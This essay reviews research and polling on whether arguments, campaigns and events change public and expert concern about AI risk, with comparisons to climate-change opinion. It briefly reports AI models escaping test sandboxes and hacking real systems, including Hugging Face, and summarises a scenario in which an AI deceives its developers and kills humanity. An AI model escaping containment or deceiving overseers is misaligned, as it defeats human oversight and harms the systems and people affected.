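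The effects also depended on people's starting beliefs. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had begun as optimists, and the optimistic statement worked only on those who had begun as pessimists. This is fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to persuade opponents.

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about how automation was likely to affect the labour market. This reduced their concerns, because most had feared worse than the research suggested. The effects on demand for policy went in opposite directions, depending on people's prior beliefs. Averages hide this kind of result. If information raised support for a policy by five points in one half of the population and lowered it by five in the other half, a researcher who looked only at the average would find no effect.

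*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 British adults of working age. Those who used generative AI felt no more at risk and liked the technology better, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy.

| Study | What people got | Beliefs and worries | Policy views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, in Berkman Klein Center | Information about automation | More accurate about the threat | No more support for preparing workers |
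| Menon and Zhang, in UC Merced | Forecasts for 2026, 2030 or 2060 | More concern, all dates together | No change |
| Battiston and colleagues | A politician's statement | More talk of job losses after the pessimistic one, no change in fear for own job | More demand for intervention, little difference on most specific policies |
| Arntz and colleagues | Scientific findings on automation | Less concern | Opposite effects, depending on prior beliefs |
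| Haslberger and colleagues | Use of generative AI | No greater sense of risk | More support for progressive social policy |

Recognizing the threat and supporting policy are only loosely connected in these studies, perhaps partly because people don't see how a given policy relates to the threat. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of a language model doing the most common core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, which both directly concern the technology shown, but not support for ordinary redistribution. Advocates of a law on testing AI models should therefore probably explain what the tests would catch, and not expect a frightening forecast to make that clear.

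The size of the effect also depends on how much people read and what the comparison is. In one experiment, some people read a mock news article about how AI improves human life, and others read one about its dangers. Which article they read strongly influenced whether they supported further development of AI. Results like this don't contradict the small effects above, because the difference between readers of two opposing articles will tend to look bigger than the difference between people who read one article and people who read none.

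### People who have heard it before

Members of the public might be hard to persuade because they know little about AI and have other things to think about. Those reasons don't apply to people who work on AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 of them, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", then read a short passage and rated the statements again.

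Each expert read one of four randomly assigned passages: a piece by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the difficulty of alignment, an excerpt from Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies, an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or, for comparison, a *Wired* article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the four passages had similar effects. Some respondents who had probably read the Aschenbrenner excerpt were scathing. One wrote that anyone with "a scientific brain" knows you can't extrapolate from a graph.

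Only 87 people reached the second round of ratings, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large shift. The results make it unlikely that short readings have a large effect, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

Field thinks many experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. Only 21% said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety and pick up its vocabulary, so the worry may have come first. The correlations were also weak,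 such as −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated.

Two much more intensive exercises had results that unfamiliarity can't explain. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes the 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. At the start, the median superforecaster put the chance at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%.

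The organisers then tried hard to bring the two groups closer to agreement. They rewarded participants for explaining their reasoning clearly, circulated the arguments, and gave prizes for predicting what the other group would say, which is hard to do without understanding its case. By the end, the superforecasters had dropped to 2.5% and the AI experts were still at 25%, so the gap had grown from fivefold to tenfold.

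The participants may have had too many questions to get through, so the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them spend 20 to 80 hours over two months on each other's arguments. Each side had to summarise the other's case in a way the other side accepted. The two sides' forecasts didn't converge either.

The explanation in the *Asterisk* essay, written by someone who doubts the more explosive forecasts, is that the arguments on both sides are weak and people are right not to change their minds much over them. Its example is a 2026 economic model by Jones and Tonetti, in which growth passes 20% and heads for infinity under some assumptions and carries on as usual under others. Readers of that paper still have to decide which assumptions to believe. The essay argues that people decide such things from a lifetime of evidence that mostly has nothing to do with AI.

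### How the same evidence can leave people far apart

Bayes' rule shows how this works. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. It is easiest to write it as odds, the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. The rule is then

new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if the claim is true ÷ how likely it is if the claim is false).

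Suppose Ana gives an AI upheaval by 2035 a 50% chance and Ben gives it 2%. They both see an AI system do a month of skilled office work unaided, and they agree that this is three times as likely if an upheaval is coming by then as if it isn't. Ana's odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%, and Ben's rise from 2:98 to 6:98, or just under 6%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 48 percentage points to 69.

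The evidence has nearly tripled Ben's estimate, but someone who had just shown it to him would probably think he had ignored it. It would take four independent pieces of evidence that strong to bring him to 62%, and the same evidence would bring Ana to 99%. Their estimates do eventually converge, but only after much more evidence than one essay or debate can supply.

This account explains well why a single argument rarely converts anyone, but it doesn't quite fit the tournament. Two people who agree about what the evidence means should move in the same direction. If the arguments justified the superforecasters' drop from 5% to 2.5%, they should also have brought the AI experts down from 25% to about 14%, but the experts didn't move. Group medians don't behave exactly like one person's beliefs, but that is a big discrepancy. So the two groups must also have disagreed about how much the arguments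 proved, and prizes for understanding the other side don't resolve that disagreement.

Measurements may be better than arguments at changing beliefs about AI. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project shortened their timelines sharply in November because of METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing, and nobody had to persuade them. But they already shared most of METR's assumptions, whereas Ben might question what the same estimate has to do with the economy.

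### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the extinction statement and sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed. The answers are dated, since they come from the first months after GPT-4's release, but they show what kinds of objection an argument has to meet. The most common objection was that other problems matter more. It was more frequent among younger people (43%) than older ones (28%), and many of the younger people's comments were about climate change.

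Some of this was a reaction to the statement's wording, which placed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people objected to that comparison, including one who called AI a problem but "not nuclear war bad". Such people might well still support a law on AI, so a campaigner could lose very little by dropping the comparison.

Another 22% said that AI was not a threat yet. One respondent couldn't get Siri to take down a text message reliably, and another had written a paper on the dangers of AI in 1984 and was still waiting for them to appear. Many seemed to think that there was no reason to worry about AI now if it couldn't cause extinction yet. Menon and Zhang's experiment suggests that telling them it could happen soon won't persuade them. David Moss, who wrote up the study, suggested explaining instead why preparations have to begin long before the danger arrives. That argument works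 whether that happens in 2030 or 2060, so the speaker won't be embarrassed if a predicted date passes.

About 9% said that people would stay in control, often arguing that a computer only does what someone programs it to do. This objection has weakened the most, because campaigners who had to answer it with theory in 2023 can now describe the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox and hacked Hugging Face. Only 3% dismissed the whole idea as science fiction, which is surprising given how much campaigners worry about comparisons to *The Terminator*.

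Moss warned that people's stated reasons may be rationalisations. Someone who says climate change is more urgent may simply dislike the idea of AI extinction, and would find another objection if a campaigner answered the first. The participants came from an online panel, and the percentages aren't weighted to represent the country. A better test would be to reply to each person's own objection and check whether they change their answer.

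### One reading, once

In nearly all of these experiments, people read one text once and answered questions immediately afterward. A real campaign repeats its message for years. Repetition might build up small effects until they last, or it might bore people. Battiston and colleagues' follow-up doesn't show which, because no participant received a second statement. Tests that rank messages against each other, like the one by Trippenbach and colleagues, don't measure the effects of repetition either.

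The people in these studies also didn't hear from anyone they trusted. Battiston and colleagues invented a politician, Menon and Zhang cited unnamed experts, and Hoes and Gilardi used headlines processed with ChatGPT. The same words might be more persuasive coming from a union leader or a family doctor. The experts in Field's study found Russell, a leading researcher in their own discipline, the most convincing of the four, but with so few readers that may be luck.

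Opponents also reply to public arguments. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement is the closest thing to a debate in this research, and it raised demand for intervention by 4.0. That is about the sum of the other two statements' effects, which were 6.7 for the warning and −2.6 for the optimistic statement. If this isn't a coincidence, an optimist's reply would cancel some of a warning's effect on demand for intervention but leave most of it. However, a politician who presents both sides fairly is much gentler than a well-funded opponent.

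By 2024, most people in the control groups had probably already come across some warning about AI. The experiments therefore measured the effect of one more message. The first warning someone hears could have a much larger effect, but researchers can no longer easily find people who haven't heard any.

Surveys also miss the effects of conversation. In Battiston and colleagues' follow-up, about half the participants said they had become politically active on automation and AI or intended to, mostly by talking about it with family, friends and colleagues. Many may have said so only to be polite. But if even a few of those conversations took place, they may have changed the minds of people who never read the statement, and experiments of this kind would not count those people.

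## Whether campaigns or events draw public attention

An experiment can measure how a text affects its readers, but not whether a real campaign reached many people or whether they would have become just as worried without it. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier, so if Americans were more worried about AI in April than in February, either the letter or the release could have been the reason.

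Frequent polls help, because they narrow down when people changed their minds. A comparison group helps more, because if people a campaign never reached became equally worried, the campaign probably didn't cause the rise in worry. But Our World in Data points out that long-running, comparable polls on AI are rare, and researchers seldom know who saw which warning.

Pollsters can also make a subject look more prominent than it is by asking about it. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years, without suggesting any answers. About 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events. When YouGov had offered people a list of threats the year before, 17% picked AI, but only 38% picked climate change. So some people will agree that AI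 could end humanity once a pollster brings it up, but it isn't on their minds. Others may think of it but be embarrassed to write it down. Unprompted questions are therefore a better test of attention, but few pollsters ask them.

### The letters of 2023

The pause letter eventually collected more than 30,000 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction followed on 30 May, and newspapers around the world covered both.

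On 3 April, twelve days after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov asked again on 20 November, six months after the extinction statement, the figure was 43%, and the share who were not concerned had risen from 40% to 47%. The two polls show no rise in concern after the extinction statement. The pause letter may have raised concern, but there was no reading from before it to compare.

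YouGov has continued to ask the question. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the result for late 2024, from a sample of 1,110, and YouGov reports the results for March and June 2025.

| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | GPT-4 and the pause letter |
| November 2023 | 43% | The extinction statement |
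| Late 2024 | 36% | The fight over SB 1047 |
| March 2025 | 37% | DeepSeek's R1 model |
| June 2025 | 43% | *AI 2027* |

The two readings from 2023 come from one-day polls and the later ones from longer surveys, so differences of two or three points mean little. But concern clearly fell after 2023, while AI continued to improve and campaigners kept warning about it.

Concern did jump in 2023 on a different question. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, 38% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2022, and 52% did in 2023. Pew did the first survey in December 2022, a couple of weeks after ChatGPT came out, and the second the following summer. In the eight months between them, millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time, OpenAI released GPT-4, Hinton left Google, and both letters appeared. The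 letters may have contributed to the rise, but there is no way to tell how much.

Pew's figure has hardly changed since, at 51%, 50% and 52% in the three years to June 2026. This suggests that neither campaigns nor events have had much effect, but the question doesn't measure degrees of worry. Someone who went from slightly worried to terrified would give the same answer both times.

Search data also shows little effect from the letters. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through both letters and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park that November. Search charts usually show each term relative to its peak or to a more popular term, so "extremely low" could still mean many people, and someone who had just read about the pause letter might have searched for "ChatGPT" or "Hinton" instead. Still, it is hard to find a lasting effect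 on any measure of public attention, and the letters' clearest effect was on officials like Guterres.

### *AI 2027*

AI 2027, a scenario published on 3 April 2025, follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI agents to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models. By late 2027 the staff have evidence that their best system is deceiving them, and readers choose between two endings. In one, the company races on and AI wipes out humanity in 2030, while in the other it slows down and a small group of people stays in control.

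JD Vance, the US vice president, read the scenario within weeks. Soon after, an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and he replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares says some of his friends took this as a bad sign, but he was pleased that Vance was engaging with the real problem. Few forecasts reach a reader that powerful, but this one may have changed Vance's thinking very little, because the race with China is central to its plot and he had been worrying about China long before he read it.

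In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction rose from 37% in March to 43% in June, and *AI 2027* came out in between. If each poll had about 1,100 respondents, as the one in late 2024 did, chance alone could produce a difference of four or five points, so the rise is probably real.

*AI 2027* probably did not cause much of it. Six per cent of American adults is about 16 million people, far more than could have read a long and fairly technical web page in two months, so most of them would have had to hear about it second-hand. YouGov also found that distrust of the accuracy of AI's information rose from 43% to 50% over the same months, and the scenario does not discuss chatbots getting facts wrong. The share of Americans who expected AI to affect society badly had been rising for longer, from 34% in December to 47% in June, as people turned against AI in general. Amodei's warning about unemployment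 also got plenty of coverage in late May.

Oddly, workers weren't any more worried about their own jobs. About 35% were concerned in June 2025, the same as in July 2023.

### The book and the essay

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that companies grow AI systems by training them and can't choose what the systems end up wanting, so a superintelligence would probably want something strange and would kill us while pursuing it. They call for an international ban on building superintelligence. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Soares had hoped that this would start a national conversation, and he thought there was a real chance that politicians, journalists and ordinary people would take the danger seriously by the end of the year.

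No poll shows that this happened. Pew's measure of concern was 50% three months before publication and 52% nine months after, a difference small enough to be chance. In the June 2026 poll that Jain reported, few voters ranked AI among their top issues. If a bestseller sold 100,000 copies and persuaded every reader, it would change the minds of only about 0.04% of American adults. The polls therefore can't show whether the book persuaded its readers, only that it didn't set off a much larger change in public opinion, at least in its first nine months.

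Matt Shumer's essay on AI and office jobs gives a cleaner test because a poll on AI and jobs happened to follow it within a week. He posted the essay on 10 February 2026, and it went viral within days. From 13 to 16 February, YouGov (2026) asked whether AI would reduce the number of jobs in the United States. About 63% thought it would, which was not significantly different from the result in September 2025. A poll that size could miss an effect of two or three points, and word might have taken longer to spread.

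### Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, reports that he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and caring more about beating their rivals than about safety. He also said that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

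Mills (2026) interviewed him for Axios the next day in *Scoop*. He had left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his shares there would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he expected that competitive pressure would make companies skip steps.

Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, then wrote on X that Coxon was correct, and his figure of more than 10% for extinction made the headlines. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes his next statement, that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" find one. A departing employee is much harder to dismiss as bitter or badly informed when the person in charge of the work agrees with him and still works at the company.

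The Associated Press said the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but that number is almost certainly X's count of views, not people. The count had reached 169 million by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal blog (paddo, 2026). Coxon said on the BBC's main Sunday politics programme that staff still at the companies were frightened too (The News International, 2026, *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says*). The following week, *TIME* ran a long article by Perrigo (2026), *The AI Tipping Point*.

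Politicians responded quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with getting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate to back the same bill. Gioino writes more cautiously in Fortune that Coxon ended the silence of officials in both parties but didn't start the fight (*After a decade of failed bills and three years of resignations*, 2026). At least one sceptic, Claire Berlinski, had called the affair a minor social media fuss that would have no effect in Congress, as Josh of Arc recounts in *What the Hell Happened This Week?* (2026). She was wrong about how much attention it would get, but the senators' support doesn't mean the bill will pass.

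The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Public First survey of 2,064 adults for *Politico*, conducted from 13 to 15 September. In the survey, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and 17% called it almost certain. About half thought AI leaders who warn of this are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

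The figures can't show a change because there are no earlier readings of these questions. The 73% also isn't comparable with YouGov's 43% from June 2025, because Quinnipiac asked whether AI could "potentially threaten human survival", which is easier to agree to than YouGov's question about the end of the human race.

Answers to questions that pollsters had asked before changed much less. In a four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) calls this the highest level since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March, but it was only three points above the August figure, and the poll's margin of error was three points. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

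The resignation drew a great deal of attention, but there is little sign that it changed many people's general view of AI within the month. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, a high figure for a story about AI policy. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that by late October voters' top issues were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

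### Why this resignation?

Other insiders had said such things before Coxon. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned and wrote on X that safety had taken second place to new products. paddo calculates that Coxon's posts got 28 times as many views as Leike's, which implies about six million for Leike. Leike was much more senior, so his posts should have got more views than Coxon's if views depended mainly on the messenger's standing.

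Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. In his account, the Hugging Face hack in July and OpenAI's breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, had dried the ground by September. Josh of Arc writes that news of the breakthrough began to spread on X in the early hours of 8 September, the day Coxon resigned. People reading about AI that evening had just learned that 10,000 AI agents had done what mathematicians had been unable to do, and had done it in 88 hours.

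This is a good explanation, but the two resignations differed in other ways. Leike complained about priorities at one company, while Coxon said everyone might die. Nobody in Hubinger's position publicly endorsed Leike's posts in such terms. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, also called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety that week.

Luck may also explain much of the public attention. In a 2006 experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts sorted about 14,000 people into separate online groups and let them download songs by unknown bands. When people could see what others in their group had downloaded, the same song came first in one group and 40th out of 48 in another. If the week of 8 September were repeated ten times, Coxon might become famous in only two or three of the repeats.

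### Events without a campaign

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the value of the chipmaker Nvidia fell by nearly $600 billion in a day. Many people in Washington date their interest in advanced AI to about then. Yet in YouGov's polling, concern about extinction was 36% before the release and 37% after. Commentators mostly discussed R1 in terms of Chinese competition and cheap computing, and hardly anyone publicly connected it to losing control of AI.

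The incidents of summer 2026 were more obviously relevant. Within about a week of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems, which was roughly what campaigners had been predicting for a decade. But most people in the Engagious focus groups that August hadn't heard of the Hugging Face hack.

Trippenbach and colleagues' best example of an event that drew public attention is the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. Searches for "AI regulation" had been near zero until late August 2025, when the press widely covered AI and suicide. Raine had died in April, but the coverage came in August because his parents sued OpenAI then. Somebody had to make the argument before his death could have this effect.

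Worry about jobs has grown more steadily than worry about extinction. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose 14 points in eleven months (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Gallup (2026) found a smaller rise on a similar question. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a seven-point rise in the share of workers who worry about their own jobs. Gallup normally asks that question in August, so the rise probably came before Coxon's resignation.

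| Question | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs in ten years (Gallup) | 73%, 2025 | 79%, 2026 |
| Workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete (Saad) | 20%, 2025 | 27%, 2026 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 |
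| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |

Job fears may have risen because more people now use AI at work and can see what it does, or because chief executives have been predicting mass unemployment throughout the same period. The polls also differ on the timing. YouGov found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026, so most of Quinnipiac's rise may have come in the summer of 2025, before the book or Shumer's essay.

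Data centres are the clearest case of concern that needed no forecast, because people can see a building site or an electricity bill for themselves. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 48% of Americans strongly oppose having one nearby. In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses.

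Americans have clearly soured on AI over the longer term. Since 2020, Research!America has asked people whether AI's potential or its risks better match their view, and the share choosing the risks has risen from about 33% to 49%. That period includes the release of ChatGPT, all four campaigns and every incident, so we can't tell from the figure which of them mattered.

### What moved concern about climate change

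Researchers have studied opinion on climate change for longer and with much better data. For *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (2012), Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of how threatened Americans felt by climate change from 2002 to 2010. They then tested five possible causes of changes in the index: extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, signals from politicians, and campaigning on both sides.

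Extreme weather had no effect on national opinion, and scientific information had very little. Politicians had some of the largest effects. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress made statements calling for action and fell when Republicans voted against environmental measures. Concern also depended on the state of the economy. Media coverage affected concern too, but the amount of coverage largely depended on what politicians did and on the economy.

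Carmichael and Brulle extended the work to 2013 in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* (2017). They used path analysis, which estimates how much of a factor's effect is direct and how much passes through other factors. Politicians' signals worked largely by generating news coverage, which made people more concerned.

If AI worked the same way, neither an escaped model nor a well-argued scenario would do much by itself, and Sanders's response to Coxon might matter more than Coxon's posts. But nine years of quarterly data is only 36 observations, not many for separating causes that tend to move together. Politicians may also speak up because voters are already worried. And a national index can hide local effects. Another 2012 study, by Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin, found that Americans were slightly more likely to believe in global warming after an unusually hot week where they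 lived, although the effect soon faded.

In *The Al Gore effect* (2011), Grant Jacobsen used a proper comparison group to study *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary in which former vice president Al Gore explains climate change. He compared purchases of carbon offsets, which are payments to cancel out one's own emissions, in postal areas within ten miles of a cinema showing the film with purchases in areas further away.

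With made-up numbers, suppose that sales near the cinemas rose from 100 to 180 a month while sales elsewhere rose from 100 to 120. The 20% rise elsewhere is what would probably have happened anyway, because of news coverage or the time of year. The film's effect is the extra rise near the cinemas:

(180 ÷ 100) ÷ (120 ÷ 100) = 1.5, or a 50% increase.

Jacobsen's actual estimate was also 50%, for the two months after the film's release. At other times, sales in the two kinds of area followed similar patterns, which makes it less likely that cinemas had chosen greener neighbourhoods where sales were already rising. A purchase is also better evidence than a survey answer. But few people bought offsets, so a 50% increase meant few additional buyers, and Jacobsen found little evidence that people who bought offsets because of the film did so again a year later.

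So a campaign can get people to act, but its effect can disappear within a year. A national poll could not have detected this campaign's effect, which is a reason not to conclude too much from the flat polls after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Where AI is different

AI incidents may be more persuasive than bad weather, at least to people who hear about them, because their causes are easier to establish. When an AI system hacks a company, its maker can confirm what happened and publish the details, whereas nobody can say with certainty that climate change caused a particular storm. Hundreds of millions of people also use AI and notice when it improves, but hardly anyone can feel the world warm by a fraction of a degree.

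The people giving the signals are different too. Amodei, Altman and Musk have all called for slower AI development, whereas oil executives did not warn on television that their product might kill everyone. The public is used to discounting what companies say in their own favour, so it may find these calls more surprising than a senator's statements.

Americans' views on climate change already depended heavily on their party by 2002, but their views on AI did not until recently. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the shares were 61% and 44%. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

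Liberals and conservatives lived through the same product launches and hack, but only liberals became more worried, which is hard to explain if events alone change minds. President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction, which fits what Brulle and his colleagues found about politicians. Liberals may also distrust AI because they dislike the technology billionaires who have supported Trump. Either way, the climate research may apply better to AI in 2027 than it would have in 2023.

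### Events and arguments together

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that a crisis can push a problem onto the political agenda, but that what happens next depends on whether someone already has an explanation and a policy ready. Public opinion on AI may work similarly, with events drawing people's attention and people using earlier arguments to interpret those events.

Much of the evidence fits the idea that public concern grows when people have both a recent event and an argument for why it matters. DeepSeek's model drew huge attention, but concern about extinction barely changed because no well-known argument connected the model to danger. Leike had the argument in 2024 but no recent event to make it vivid, while Coxon had both. The Hugging Face hack impressed the Engagious groups, but only after someone had told them about it and explained why it mattered.

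A much older case comes from nuclear power. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at an unsafe reactor, opened in American cinemas on 16 March 1979. Twelve days later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but millions of people had just seen a film about how a reactor could go wrong. Still, nobody can say how Americans would have reacted without the film.

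All of these cases share the weakness that people picked them afterwards because they fit. The interpretation also may not come from campaigners. The Engagious participants were already thinking of science fiction films, so Hollywood may have supplied most of it decades ago.

A researcher could test the idea properly by randomly dividing people into four groups. One would read an argument that AI systems may escape control, one would read a plain account of a real incident, one would read both, and one would read neither. If events and arguments reinforce each other, then

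both − argument only − incident only + neither

should be clearly above zero. Say 40% of the people who read neither are worried, 42% of those who read only the argument, and 43% of those who read only about the incident. If the two effects simply added up, 45% of those who read both would be worried. If the figure were 52%, the combination would be worth seven extra points. To have a good chance of detecting an effect that size, the researcher would need about 1,600 people in each group. It would be best to leave a few weeks between the argument and the incident, because the claim is about arguments people have already heard, and to choose an incident that few of them know about.

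Outside an experiment, a pollster could ask the same people every week what they think the country's biggest problems are, without mentioning AI, and then ask what warnings about AI they have come across. After the next incident, the pollster could compare people who had already heard the argument with people who hadn't, matching them on how concerned they were at the start, since those who had heard it may already have been more inclined to worry. If they became more worried than the others, and were more likely to describe the incident as a loss of control rather than ordinary hacking, that would be good evidence that earlier campaigns had some effect. If everyone reacted in the same way, the incident itself probably caused most of the reaction.
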